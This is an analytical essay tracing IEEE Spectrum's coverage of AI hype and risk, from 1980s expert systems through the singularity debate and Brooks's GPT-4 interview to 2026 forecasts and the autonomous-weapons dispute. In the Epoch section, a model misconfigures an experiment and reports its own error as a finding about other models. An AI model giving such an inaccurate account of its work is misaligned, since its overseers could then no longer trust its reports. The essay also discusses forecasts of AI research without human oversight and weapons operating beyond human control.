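# How IEEE Spectrum's editors and writers have judged AI hype and risk

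## The magazine, its editors and its AI coverage in the 1980s

IEEE Spectrum is the general magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the world's largest professional body of engineers. The IEEE says the magazine first came out in January 1964, the year after the American Institute of Electrical Engineers and the Institute of Radio Engineers merged to form the IEEE. The magazine's writers have covered artificial intelligence (AI) since at least the early 1980s, through one boom that collapsed and another that produced large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce language. Throughout, they have had to judge claims that AI is about to transform work and society, and claims that it may do serious harm.

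The magazine's readers are mostly people who build things. The print edition goes every month to the IEEE's 400,000 members and the website draws about a million visitors a month, according to the Azbee Awards' *IEEE Spectrum's Harry Goldstein's Insightful Commentary on Technology*, which the magazine submitted as a prize entry. Such readers ought to make it harder for the magazine to exaggerate. A video of a robot picking up a wet glass once will not much impress an engineer who has spent months getting a robot to do it. But engineers also earn their living from new technology, and most people like to read that their own field matters.

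The IEEE's ownership also relieves the magazine of some pressures and creates others. The IEEE runs research conferences, publishes engineering journals and is responsible for technical standards such as Ethernet and Wi-Fi, according to IEEE Spectrum's About page in January 2022. Because members receive the magazine with their membership, it does not have to win each reader with an alarming cover. But the IEEE has an interest in the standing of the fields it serves, including AI, and the magazine sells advertising to companies in those fields. Robotics Press' *IEEE Spectrum*, a directory entry that assesses the magazine as a place to advertise, calls it a "high-ROI channel" (one with a high return on investment) for robotics vendors.

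IEEE members also have a say in the magazine's general direction. According to the IEEE, an editorial board drawn from across its technical fields discusses where the magazine should focus its reporting. In January 2022 the editor in chief chaired the board, which was advisory. Its members were nine academics and people from Intel, Huawei, the venture-capital firm Lux Capital and the defence company Elbit Systems of America. Some of the magazine's advisers therefore worked for companies with money in the technologies it was judging, though a seat on the board is not evidence of influence over any particular article.

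### The people and their posts

Susan Hassler was editor in chief in September 2019, when IEEE Spectrum listed Glenn Zorpette as executive editor and Harry Goldstein as editorial director for digital. She still held the post in January 2022. Goldstein later succeeded her, and by April 2024 he was signing the Editor's Note, a column traditionally written by a magazine's top editor. A Robotics Press entry that mentions the October 2025 issue also names him as editor in chief.

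Zorpette had become editorial director for content development by January 2022. He holds a degree in electrical engineering from Brown University and is a Fellow of the IEEE (IEEE.tv, *Glenn Zorpette*). *A Complete Bibliography of Publications in IEEE Spectrum (1980–1989)* (Beebe, 2020) lists a survey of power and energy under his byline as early as January 1985.

Evan Ackerman, who writes about robots, and Eliza Strickland, who covers AI, were both senior editors in January 2022. Strickland joined the magazine in 2011. She had previously run a daily science blog for *Discover* and has a master's degree in journalism from Columbia University, according to the Computer History Museum's *Eliza Strickland*. The 2022 masthead is the strongest dated evidence for the posts of Zorpette, Ackerman and Strickland, and any of them may have changed jobs by late 2026. There is better evidence for Goldstein's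 position, but only up to about the end of 2025.

### Who is speaking in a Spectrum article

The magazine's editorial stance here means the outlook that shows in what its editors commission, how they frame it and what they sign, whether or not they declare it as policy. Readers have to infer this stance, and some pieces published under the Spectrum name are better evidence of it than others.

Signed opinion pieces by the staff are the best evidence of their views. In his April 2024 column, "Travels with Perplexity AI", Goldstein used a trip with an AI search service to explore what generative AI (AI that produces text or images) might be good for. The prize entry presents the column as a celebration of innovation. Two months later he wrote about solar power from space under a headline calling it a great idea whose time may never come. A single column is a poor guide to an editor's general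 attitude toward technology, since an editor can be enthusiastic about one technology and doubtful about another within a few months.

Interviews and commissioned articles by outsiders are harder to interpret as evidence of the editors' views. The editors choose the speaker, the questions and usually the headline, but the claims are the speaker's or writer's own. Spectrum also runs guest posts, which carry a notice that the views are the author's. Under a disclaimer that covers the whole magazine, "Articles do not represent official positions of IEEE," and each author is responsible for the substance of their article. Strictly, then, even an editor in chief's column represents only the editor in chief's views.

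In response to generative AI, the IEEE has set rules for its use in writing and reviewing articles. Authors who include AI-generated content must name the system, identify the sections that contain the material and briefly describe the level of use. They don't have to disclose using AI for editing and grammar, though the IEEE recommends it. Reviewers may not use a public AI platform to generate any part of a review, because manuscripts under review are confidential and such systems generally learn from what users type in.

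Those rules are for scholarly papers. Newsrooms have other concerns, chiefly keeping readers' trust, and their policies vary. OpenNews' *Creating a Public AI Policy for Your Newsroom* reports that *MIT Technology Review* promises its writers will not draft any part of an article with generative AI, while the *Texas Tribune* speaks of "cautious experimentation" and requires rigorous checking before it publishes any machine-written text. In a 2025 survey that OpenNews cites, 52 percent of 1,128 respondents said it was very important to them that newsrooms disclose AI use in writing.

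None of this shows how Spectrum's own staff use AI tools. A newsroom rule on those tools would not be an institutional position on AI, whatever it allowed. Whether an editor thinks AI will remake the world or is overrated, they could forbid machine-drafted copy because it may contain errors, and still let reporters use AI to transcribe interviews.

### Expert systems and the prediction of 1984

Excitement about AI in the early 1980s centered on expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules taken from human specialists. Spectrum explained the idea in an August 1983 article. Its subtitle, as Beebe gives it, lists the components of an expert system: a collection of facts, rules of thumb, and methods for applying the rules and drawing inferences.

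The program compared the conditions of each rule with the facts of a case. A medical system might have a rule that fever with a stiff neck suggests meningitis. If a patient's file listed both symptoms, the program added "possible meningitis" to its facts and then looked for further rules that now applied, perhaps one about which test to order. The method worked only if somebody had interviewed enough specialists and written down enough rules.

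In August 1983 Spectrum ran an article headlined "Expert systems: Limited but powerful", a fairly accurate judgment in retrospect. The magazine devoted much of its November issue that year to the next generation of computers. In it, Robert Kahn, one of the designers of the Internet, wrote that microelectronics and AI together might produce machines "both fast and smart". The computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth wrote in the same issue about putting human knowledge into machine-readable form.

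John Horgan, who later wrote *The End of Science*, was on the staff at about this time; his byline appears from January 1984. In a December 2020 Scientific American column, *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*, he recalled that Spectrum had produced a special issue, which he dated to 1984, on how AI would transform the world. One of the articles he edited was by Hayes-Roth, who expected AI to soon replace lawyers, doctors, financial specialists and other professionals.

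The issue was almost certainly that of June 1984. In it, *The machine as partner of the new professional* (Hayes-Roth, Wallich and colleagues, 1984) examined how high technology was affecting work, in 11 short articles. The subtitle supports Horgan's main point. It said that instruments were producing more data than the mind could process, and that expert systems "are coming to the rescue but may soon usurp human roles". The tone is different, however, because the title calls the machine a partner and the subtitle says "may". Magazine editors often write titles and subtitles, so it is hard to know whether the stronger wording came from Hayes-Roth or an editor.

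Horgan's description of the whole issue is less accurate. In *Beyond 1984*, on the two pages before the set, Rubinstein (1984) introduced a theme he called "technology and the individual". He began with the origins of the great professions and the 13 May 1884 meeting where Edison, Bell and five colleagues founded the first American institute of electrical engineers. Expert systems were one of many subjects in the issue. Spectrum had also commissioned a Harris poll of engineers about their jobs and careers, and other contributors wrote about hospitals and factories.

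Some of that writing was critical. Suzanne Iacono and Rob Kling wrote that secretaries and clerks were often enthusiastic about new office technology until they found that short-sighted managers were using it to isolate them further. A year earlier, Fred Guterl of the staff had complained that hardly anyone had studied, or planned for, the effect of automation on society. Horgan, looking back after 36 years, may have merged the June 1984 issue with the more technical one of November 1983. Either way, his memory of general exuberance is good evidence of his own attitude but only fair evidence of the magazine's tone.

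The prediction also reached readers outside engineering. In October 1984 *Harper's* published *The computer and the professional* (Hayes-Roth, 1984), in which Hayes-Roth predicted that computers would threaten the jobs of lawyers and doctors.

### The slump and Hayes-Roth's answer

An AI winter, a period of disillusionment and falling funding, began not long afterward. Mind Matters (2021), a news site that retold Horgan's story, dates the start of the winter to 1984. That is too early, and Horgan did not claim it. In February 1986 he was still writing fairly cheerfully for Spectrum about roboticists who studied dolphins and slugs for ideas.

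Spectrum reported the cooling as it happened. In June 1987 Karen Fitzgerald and Paul Wallich covered the race among Japan, the United States and Europe to build intelligent machines in "Next-generation race bogs down". According to the subtitle, all three were still far from their declared goals. Wallich had also contributed to the June 1984 set on technology and work, so both he and the magazine covered the promise and the disappointment within three years. That counts against the idea that Spectrum simply accepted the hype until one editor later recognized it as hype.

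In 1998, while researching his book *The Undiscovered Mind*, Horgan tracked Hayes-Roth down and asked how the predictions had held up. Hayes-Roth laughed and told him, "You've got a mean streak." He then conceded that AI had not lived up to expectations, because human minds are very complicated systems, shaped by both evolution and learning, that can deal with dozens of variables at once. He said a program that played chess could not easily be adapted to do anything else, which he called an example of "nonrecurrent engineering".

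Engineers normally use a phrase like that for the one-off cost of designing a product, which they must pay again for the next design. It also describes the problem with expert systems precisely. Rules drawn from heart specialists were of no use in a tax office. To replace experts in ten professions, developers would have had to do the interviewing and rule-writing ten times, and then keep ten sets of rules up to date. The 1984 forecast could come true only if each new profession took less effort than the last, which did not happen.

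Hayes-Roth's explanation of why one kind of AI had stalled does not fit large language models well, because they do not have to be rebuilt for each task. A developer trains one model, and users then use it for contracts, computer code and medical questions.

### What Horgan concluded

Horgan drew a much wider lesson. By 2020 he had decided that machines "will never equal, let alone surpass, our intelligence", though he called this his guess and his hope. He recalled that as a young science writer he had deferred to authorities like Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, and believed that researchers would one day build a flexible, all-purpose machine intelligence like HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but had gradually come to doubt it.

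Horgan offered two kinds of support for it. One was recent complaints about hype. A group led by the genomics researcher Benjamin Haibe-Kains had criticised a Google Health paper on breast-cancer diagnosis for giving too little detail about its methods and code. A review had found that only 15 percent of AI studies shared their code. The technology analyst Jeffrey Funk had examined 40 AI start-ups for Spectrum, Horgan's old magazine, and found many of them much less valuable to society than the hype suggested. Horgan also quoted the AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus, who warned that overselling might bring on another AI winter.

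These criticisms of how companies and researchers reported their results in 2020 were fair, but they were a poor forecast. No AI winter followed, and general-purpose models soon took on the kind of varied, real-world problems that Horgan's column had described as out of reach.

Horgan was as skeptical of warnings about AI as he was of its promises. When Elon Musk called superintelligent AI the biggest existential crisis facing humanity, Horgan asked in Scientific American whether it was really worse than climate change or nuclear weapons. He suspected that Musk, an investor in AI, was promoting the technology by frightening people about it. He may be right about Musk, but a warning can be true even if the person giving it has a commercial motive.

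Horgan's other reason was that the mind remained as mysterious as ever, despite enormous advances in neuroscience, genetics and AI itself. This does not justify his "never", because programmers built machines that beat the world's best chess players without first finding out how a grandmaster thinks, and the same might happen with other abilities. The argument is stronger if "intelligence" includes conscious experience, which no test of performance can detect for certain. Horgan had based his case on consciousness when he wrote about the singularity for Spectrum in 2008.

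## Glenn Zorpette on the singularity and GPT-4, 2008 to 2023

Horgan's 2008 article was part of a special report that Spectrum's editors commissioned on the singularity, a supposed point at which machines smarter than people design still smarter ones and change becomes too fast to foresee. Glenn Zorpette introduced the report with a signed essay, *Waiting for the Rapture*. In 2023 he interviewed the roboticist Rodney Brooks about OpenAI's large language model GPT-4. The essay is much better evidence of Zorpette's own views, because most of the claims in the interview were Brooks's.

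### The argument of "Waiting for the Rapture"

Zorpette began with religion, writing that people in every culture have longed to escape death. He asked readers to remember this when they considered the "singularitarians", many of whom expected uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer, within several decades. An uploaded person could move from one mechanical body to the next, or into a virtual paradise, and never die. This idea is behind the joke that the singularity is "the rapture of the geeks", after the Christian belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven.

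He then described how the singularity is supposed to work. Engineers build a computer with greater-than-human intelligence, which designs a smarter one, and the cycle repeats every few weeks or days. This cheap intelligence sets off economic growth that far exceeds that of the Industrial Revolution. Zorpette acknowledged that many clever people accepted some version of the story, and that some versions left out immortality.

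Zorpette also complained that his own profession, the science press, kept running "respectful and essentially credulous" articles about the singularity. An editor loses some self-respect by running a story about UFOs, but the singularity had impressive advocates, above all the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Zorpette pointed out that these people had usually made their names in fields unrelated to neuroscience or biology. His complaint is fair, and Spectrum had taken a similar risk in 1984, when it published an article by Hayes-Roth, a specialist in expert systems, about the future of professions other than his own.

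Zorpette asked why "a mere journalist" should doubt Kurzweil's conclusion that some people now alive will live indefinitely, and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong." He followed this assertion with reasons, arguing that believers extrapolated too freely and misunderstood neuroscience, physiology and philosophy. Most of all, he said, they expected the necessary advances to arrive just in time to save themselves.

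Zorpette wrote that someone obsessed with dying gets no comfort from a computer that becomes conscious in 400 years, and wants it in 25 at most. He thought that timetable grossly overestimated the speed of technical progress and underestimated the brain. The contributors who had written about the brain agreed that researchers knew almost nothing about how it produces consciousness. Without that understanding, engineers were unlikely to build a copy within 25 years.

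Zorpette called the brain "a very powerful and very odd computer" and conceded that a machine could in principle reproduce everything it does, including consciousness. "It's a matter of time," he wrote. He also expected computers to become "really and truly ridiculously powerful". He disagreed with Kurzweil about dates and about immortality. Horgan later went further, saying that machines will never equal human intelligence.

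### Motives, uploading and self-improving machines

Neither the comparison with religion nor the remark about convenient dates shows that the forecast is false, because both are about the believers. Geraci made the scholarly case for the comparison in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, tracing the belief in uploading and transcendent machines to Judaeo-Christian ideas about the apocalypse. He named Spectrum itself among the influential publications that had spread the belief. Even if Geraci is right about where the belief came from, it could still be true. Johannes Kepler, for example, discovered the laws of planetary motion while looking for a divine harmony in the heavens.

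The predicted dates are a better reason for suspicion. If forecasters keep choosing dates just inside their own life expectancy, hope is probably affecting their estimates, and those estimates deserve less weight. But this argument applies only to people who look forward to the singularity. Zorpette mentioned science-fiction writers who had imagined machines preying on humanity, and an early date would not comfort anyone who expects that.

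His point about neuroscience is evidence mostly against uploading. To upload someone, engineers would have to record whatever in that person's brain holds their memories and character, and then get a computer to run it. Brooks later wrote in an essay on his own website that hundreds of people had spent thirty years studying a worm with just 302 neurons, and a project to simulate the worm was not yet halfway there. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons. Brooks suggested that uploading was at least a couple of centuries away.

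A machine that designs better machines only has to be good at AI research, and its developers might get it there without copying or understanding a brain. Zorpette described both this idea and uploading near the start of his essay, then aimed nearly all his evidence at uploading. He also said that the idea of a conscious machine was central to every version of the singularity. But his own account of how it would happen doesn't require one, since a program can find a better chip design whether or not it experiences anything.

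In his defense, the essay's subtitle said only that technology would not make our lives "indefinitely long", and he never argued that self-improving machines were impossible. But he mocked the runaway growth and the virtual paradise in the same tone, so a reader could easily have thought he had refuted both.

### The contributors

Zorpette explained how the editors had picked their writers. They invited half a dozen people whose work had impressed them and, with a few exceptions, found people who were not on record as either accepting or rejecting "singularity dogma". Nanowerk's *The singularity* (2008) lists the contents with a line on most of the articles. The main contributors took these positions:

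- Rodney Brooks, then at MIT, argued in *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (2008) that powerful AI would not arrive in a sudden "big bang", because it was already evolving alongside people.
- Robin Hanson, an economist, warned that people could find themselves out of work if machines of merely human intellect became cheap enough.
- Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, neuroscientists, expected machines to become conscious someday and proposed a way to tell whether they had.
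- John Horgan argued that singularity enthusiasts underestimated the intricacy of the brain.
- Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher, thought the case rested on baseless extrapolation. The subtitle of his *Singular Simplicity* (2008) calls the story "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong".
- Richard Jones, a nanotechnology researcher, objected that tiny robots able to repair every flaw in the body would violate the laws of physics.
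- Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist whose 1993 essay launched the modern singularity movement, answered the skeptics and described the signs to watch for.

Paul Wallich, who had covered AI for the magazine in the 1980s, added a scorecard of "true believers, atheists, and agnostics".

The articles covered a wide range of subjects, but most of the writers doubted at least part of the idea of the singularity. Vinge was the only one closely identified with it, though the editors gave him the last word. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* also lists Kurzweil among the essayists, but Nanowerk's list has no article by him, so Kurzweil, whom Zorpette criticized most, seems not to have had an article in which to reply. Hanson's contribution has probably lasted best, because it required only cheap machines about as capable as people, not consciousness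 or superhuman intelligence.

A blogger more sympathetic to the singularity replied on 21 June in *IEEE Spectrum issue on the Singularity* (2008). He complained that many of the authors had aimed their scorn at immortality, uploading and runaway AI, which he considered "emotional distractions" from the key issues. Runaway AI looks much less like a distraction in 2026. He and Zorpette partly agreed about immortality, since Zorpette had also complained of "too much fixation on death avoidance", although he then spent most of his own essay on it.

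Other readers liked the religious comparison. The religious magazine First Things quoted Zorpette's attack on Kurzweil with approval in *Singularity Watch*, although it mistook Zorpette for a futurist. Horgan, who debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit, called the summit "a revival meeting for the faithful" in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* and added that Kurzweil had seemed all too sincere.

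### An economic test

Spectrum returned to the subject on 8 October 2018, the day the Yale economist William Nordhaus won a share of the Nobel prize. The blog post *Professor Nordhaus looked for leading indicators of a Singularity back in 2015* (2024) gives the article's headline as "Economics Nobel Prize Winner Sees No Singularity on the Horizon". The skepticism it reported was more useful than Zorpette's, because Nordhaus had worked out what the economy should look like if a singularity were approaching and checked whether it looked that way.

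The key question for Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, was how easily information can replace conventional inputs such as labor. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is 1.25 and computing becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, firms use about 1.25 percent more computing relative to labor. Their spending on computing therefore rises relative to their spending on labor, despite the lower price, and computing's share of the economy grows. If the elasticity were below 1, that share would shrink.

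A post on Hanson's blog, *Failed Singularity Model*, describes a typical run of the model. Labor stays constant, the elasticity is 1.25, and technology makes capital 10 percent more productive every year. At first this hardly affects total output, because information capital is a small part of the economy. As its share grows, the same 10 percent adds more to total output, so economic growth accelerates to a singularity without faster innovation or machines that design smarter machines.

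Nordhaus derived six tests from the model. For instance, productivity growth should be speeding up, but it was slowing down. Capital's share of income should be heading toward 100 percent. According to the post on Hanson's blog, the best estimates had the opposite sign from the prediction on four of the six tests. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, takes Nordhaus to mean that no singularity will come before 2100. Spectrum's article also mentioned that unemployment had not risen systematically, and acknowledged that believers would consider a three-year-old paper out of date.

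Nordhaus's tests are limited less by the age of the data than by their reliance on productivity and income shares, which describe whole economies. If AI first speeds up AI research inside a few companies, national statistics might barely change until the process is well advanced. His tests were good evidence that no singularity had reached the economy by 2015, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the century.

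### Brooks on performance and competence

Brooks had written regularly for Spectrum before Zorpette interviewed him. *My IEEE Spectrum Columns and Articles* lists his 12 monthly columns from mid-2021 to mid-2022 and longer articles from 2008, 2017 and 2018. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2021), he wrote that AI would not surpass human intelligence anytime soon. He said that nearly every successful use of AI either had a person somewhere in the loop or was one where a mistake would have only minor consequences.

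In 2008 the editors mostly looked for writers who had not taken sides. Brooks had done so many times by May 2023, and Zorpette knew what Brooks was likely to say about GPT-4.

Spectrum headlined the interview "Just Calm Down About GPT-4 Already". The blog post *Rodney Brooks Talks about AI* (2023) reprints the interview's opening. Zorpette's introduction called the reaction to large language models a "textbook example" of the amazement and anxiety that often follow a technical triumph, and credited Brooks with the view that we have been here many times. Zorpette also mentioned that he had met Brooks at a summit where Brooks was receiving the Founders Medal from the IEEE, which owns the magazine.

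The headline took its tone from Brooks, who had written "Calm down people" on 1 January 2023. *What Will Transformers Transform?*, which he published that March, repeats the line but also says he expected the models to lead to some valuable tools. Spectrum's headline was a plain instruction to the reader.

Zorpette's first question was a summary of Brooks's views. He reminded Brooks of a 2017 article, "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Prediction", in which Brooks had said that he wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) to exist but that research on it was going badly. AGI means an AI system that can flexibly perform most mental tasks at about human level. Zorpette then said his impression was that Brooks did not think GPT-4 made AGI possible "within a decade or so". "You're exactly right," Brooks replied. The question showed that Zorpette had done his reading, and it got Brooks to state a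 clear position, but it did not challenge that position.

The other topics listed at the top of the interview were whether companies selling language models would ever justify their valuations, when fully self-driving cars would arrive, and what opportunities existed in warehouse robotics, Brooks's own business. None was about whether the models might do harm. Zorpette treated anxiety about AI as a familiar reaction to new technology and seems not to have pursued it further.

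Brooks mainly argued that people mistake performance for competence. When a person does one thing well, we guess what else they can do, and we are usually right because we know what people are like. His example was a program, made by Google as he remembered it, that had labeled a photograph as people playing Frisbee in the park. A person who could say that would also know that you can't eat a Frisbee and roughly how far someone can throw one, but the program had none of that knowledge.

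The argument is right about that program, but the example was already out of date for GPT-4, which could answer questions like these easily. Tangermann's *AI Expert Says ChatGPT Is Way Stupider Than People Realize* quotes a more relevant complaint from the same interview. Brooks had asked language models for help with "arcane coding". By his account, they answered with complete confidence but were completely wrong about half the time, and he could spend two or three hours on an answer before finding out. A language model's confident tone is a poor sign that it knows the answer, even though the same tone is fairly reliable in a colleague.

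Asked whether language models could become AGI, Brooks said no, because they have no underlying model of the world and deal only in correlations between words. They are good at producing what an answer should sound like, he said, "which is different from what an answer should be". But he said he found them "a little surprising", and concluded that much of human language must be rote.

This last step is weaker than the rest. If we can't infer a system's abilities from one good answer, we can't infer its successors' limits from one bad answer either. Brooks needed a separate reason to think that training on text could never produce something that works as a model of the world, and his bad experiences with code did not provide one.

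### Both pieces against the evidence of 2026

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published new estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The estimates, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), started from METR's investigation of the AI company Anthropic. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues put AI's own contribution at 1.7 times, which is about 2 to the power of 0.8.

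Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 was below 4 percent even in the most aggressive version of their model. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They roughly mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

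The dates depend on the method. Extrapolating from what people report about their own productivity gives mid-2028, while the group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. Lifland and colleagues warn that they wrote quickly and that self-reports may be too optimistic. Their largest piece of evidence also concerns only one company. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) nevertheless read the public version of METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

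A small experiment points the same way. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with help from either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others reached in eight, a 1.8-times speed-up. This result compares two models on one task, so it does not confirm the 1.7, which is about a whole company's progress.

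These results matter only to the part of Zorpette's essay about self-improving machines. AI now helps to make better AI, which is the first step of the process he described in 2008, although people are still involved and each generation takes far longer than days. He thought 25 years was much too soon for a conscious machine, and that period ends in 2033. If the new forecasts are even roughly right, machines that outdo human researchers will arrive well before then. The forecasts don't make uploading look any closer, and Zorpette's skepticism about it still holds.

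His suspicion about motives doesn't fit the new forecasters. Lifland and colleagues dread what they predict will come early. They want companies to pause or slow down because they expect developers to fail at alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

The forecasts also count against Brooks's answer about AGI. The decade that Zorpette mentioned runs to about 2033, and "virtually every task" is a higher bar than AGI. But Brooks's point about performance and competence has held up much better, as tests by the research group Epoch AI show. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The October round had six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026)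 in *The Epoch Brief*. The two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

One of the failures resembles what Brooks described in his interview. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A person able to run the experiment would probably have noticed the mistake.

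In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with newer models. Again none met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so a leading score did not mean that a model could do the job.

The tests give less support to Brooks's other claims. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work, so the coding errors he complained about in 2023 no longer illustrate their limits well. Epoch had also dropped one chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and now partly automates that step. It is also hard to see how a system that was only "looking it up", as Brooks put it, could meet two-thirds of the requirements for somebody else's research job.

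Epoch's and METR's results are compatible because a model can save researchers a lot of time while they are there to catch its mistakes. Brooks described this arrangement in 2021, with a person somewhere in the loop. Lifland and colleagues forecast that in 2027 AI research will no longer need a human in the loop.

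## Evan Ackerman on armed robots and robot hype since 2012

The argument over removing human control began much earlier with weapons. Late in 2012, Human Rights Watch called for a treaty to ban autonomous weapons before armies adopted them. Such weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. About a week later, in *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*, Ackerman told readers that they shouldn't be terrified. "We're unashamedly pro-robot around here," he wrote, but added that he took the issue very seriously. He was plainly stating an editorial stance, though "we" probably meant Spectrum's robotics writers and not the whole magazine.

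### The case against a preemptive ban

Ackerman hated the phrase "killer robots", which he considered a deliberate attempt to scare people who don't know how robots work. He argued that a robot has no motives and executes a program that a person wrote, so if someone programs a robot to attack people at random, the danger is that person.

Human Rights Watch's video featured the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who said that no machine could tell a little girl pointing an ice cream at it from someone pointing a rifle. Ackerman expected robots to become better at this than people "in the very near future", because they could combine high-resolution cameras, infrared, radar and data from other robots. Smoke or the destruction of the robot next to them would not distract them much. A robot that still couldn't tell could hold fire, since it does not have to protect itself. If a robot made a mistake, engineers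 could correct the program in every robot, which no army can do with its soldiers.

Ackerman called a ban impractical because robots were already a major part of the military, and shortsighted because military robotics had benefited civilians. He had no doubt there would be accidents, but he judged armed robots by whether they would do people in conflict more good than harm overall.

Ackerman was right that a machine could tell an ice cream cone from a rifle. Computer vision has improved enormously since 2012, and machines can now do this easily in good conditions. But soldiers have to tell civilians from combatants, and seeing a weapon is not enough to do that. A farmer may carry a rifle to guard his goats, and a soldier who wants to surrender may still be holding one. Ackerman's sensors would measure height, weight and metal, which are weak evidence of what a person intends.

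### Learned behavior and the Pentagon's directive

Ackerman's account of programming fits the expert systems of the 1980s, in which people wrote every rule, but it fits machine learning badly. In machine learning, engineers choose the examples and the training method, which adjusts many numbers until the system's answers match the examples. The robot still executes a program, but nobody wrote the rule it uses to recognize a rifle, and the engineers may not be able to find that rule.

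Suppose that nearly every rifle in the training pictures was held by a man standing on sand. The system may learn to rely partly on the sand, and then mistake a shovel in a desert village for a gun. A rule to hold fire when uncertain would not help, because the system would have high confidence in its mistake. Engineers could retrain it, but retraining can change its other responses, so they would have to test it again. Until they fixed it, every robot running the same software would have the same fault.

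People would still be responsible for such a weapon, as Ackerman insisted. But it would be much harder to say who was responsible if the programmers, the officers who bought it and the commander who sent it out had all meant it to spare civilians.

Ackerman also cited a new Pentagon policy to reassure readers. He wrote that Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, had signed directives under which military robots would "never, ever, ever" operate without a human in the loop. The news report he quoted doesn't support this. According to the report, officials would have to certify that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment in the use of force". A commander might meet that standard by deciding to launch a weapon that then chose its own targets.

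In a 2016 guest post for IEEE Spectrum, *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, the physicist Mark Gubrud wrote that many people had misread the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 as requiring a human in the loop. A notice said the views were his alone. The directive did not define "appropriate levels", and it told senior officials to certify weapons that select and kill people without human intervention, which would be pointless if it banned them. Gubrud's example was a long-range anti-ship missile that would use its own computers to tell enemy ships from civilian ones. The Pentagon classed it as "semi-autonomous", so it did not need certification.

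Ackerman was therefore wrong about the directive. His reassurance was also hard to reconcile with the rest of his case, because if a person had to approve every attack, armies would never use the independent judgment he was defending.

### The open letter of 2015

On 28 July 2015 more than 1,000 AI researchers, roboticists and others called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Their letter, *Autonomous Weapons* (2015), hosted by the Future of Life Institute, gave the example of armed quadcopters that search for people meeting certain criteria and kill them. It excluded cruise missiles and drones whose targets people choose. The signatories mainly feared an arms race. According to NPR's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015), they warned that all significant military powers could mass-produce such weapons because, unlike nuclear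 weapons, they need no costly or rare materials.

They also worried about their field. The AI researcher Stuart Russell had told diplomats in Geneva that April that his colleagues were starting to see autonomous weapons as damaging to AI's reputation (Human Rights Watch, 2015).

The next day Ackerman (2015), in *We should not ban 'Killer Robots,' and here's why*, replied that nobody could prevent armed robots from existing. He wrote that the real question was whether they could outperform armed people in combat, "resulting in fewer casualties on both sides". He thought a robot could follow rules of engagement by checking whether the target has a weapon, has pointed it and has fired it. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes his comparison with self-driving cars. He argued that you should let a car drive if it is even 5 percent more likely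 than you to keep you safe, and asked, if armed robots could reduce casualties, "aren't we then ethically obligated to develop them?"

This was a more careful case than the one he had made in 2012. He allowed that armed robots might currently be more dangerous than soldiers, and he asked for a way to make them ethical. But the comparison with cars overlooks that an opposing army would soon learn to fool the robots by hiding its rifles or making civilians look armed, while other drivers don't study a car's software to find ways to fool it. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots*, which welcomed the rebuttal, raised another difficulty. Software that can tell civilians from combatants could advise a human soldier instead, so a fair test would compare the robot with a soldier who has the same software.

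His question also leaves out any change in the number of battles. According to the letter, replacing soldiers with machines reduces the owner's casualties and so lowers "the threshold for going to battle". Suppose robots killed 20 percent fewer people in each battle, but governments that no longer feared losing soldiers fought 50 percent more battles. Total deaths would rise by 20 percent (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). Ackerman conceded the risk but said it had existed ever since someone threw a rock instead of walking up and punching an enemy, and that missiles had already made the bar "pretty low". The bar could still fall further, and he did not estimate how far.

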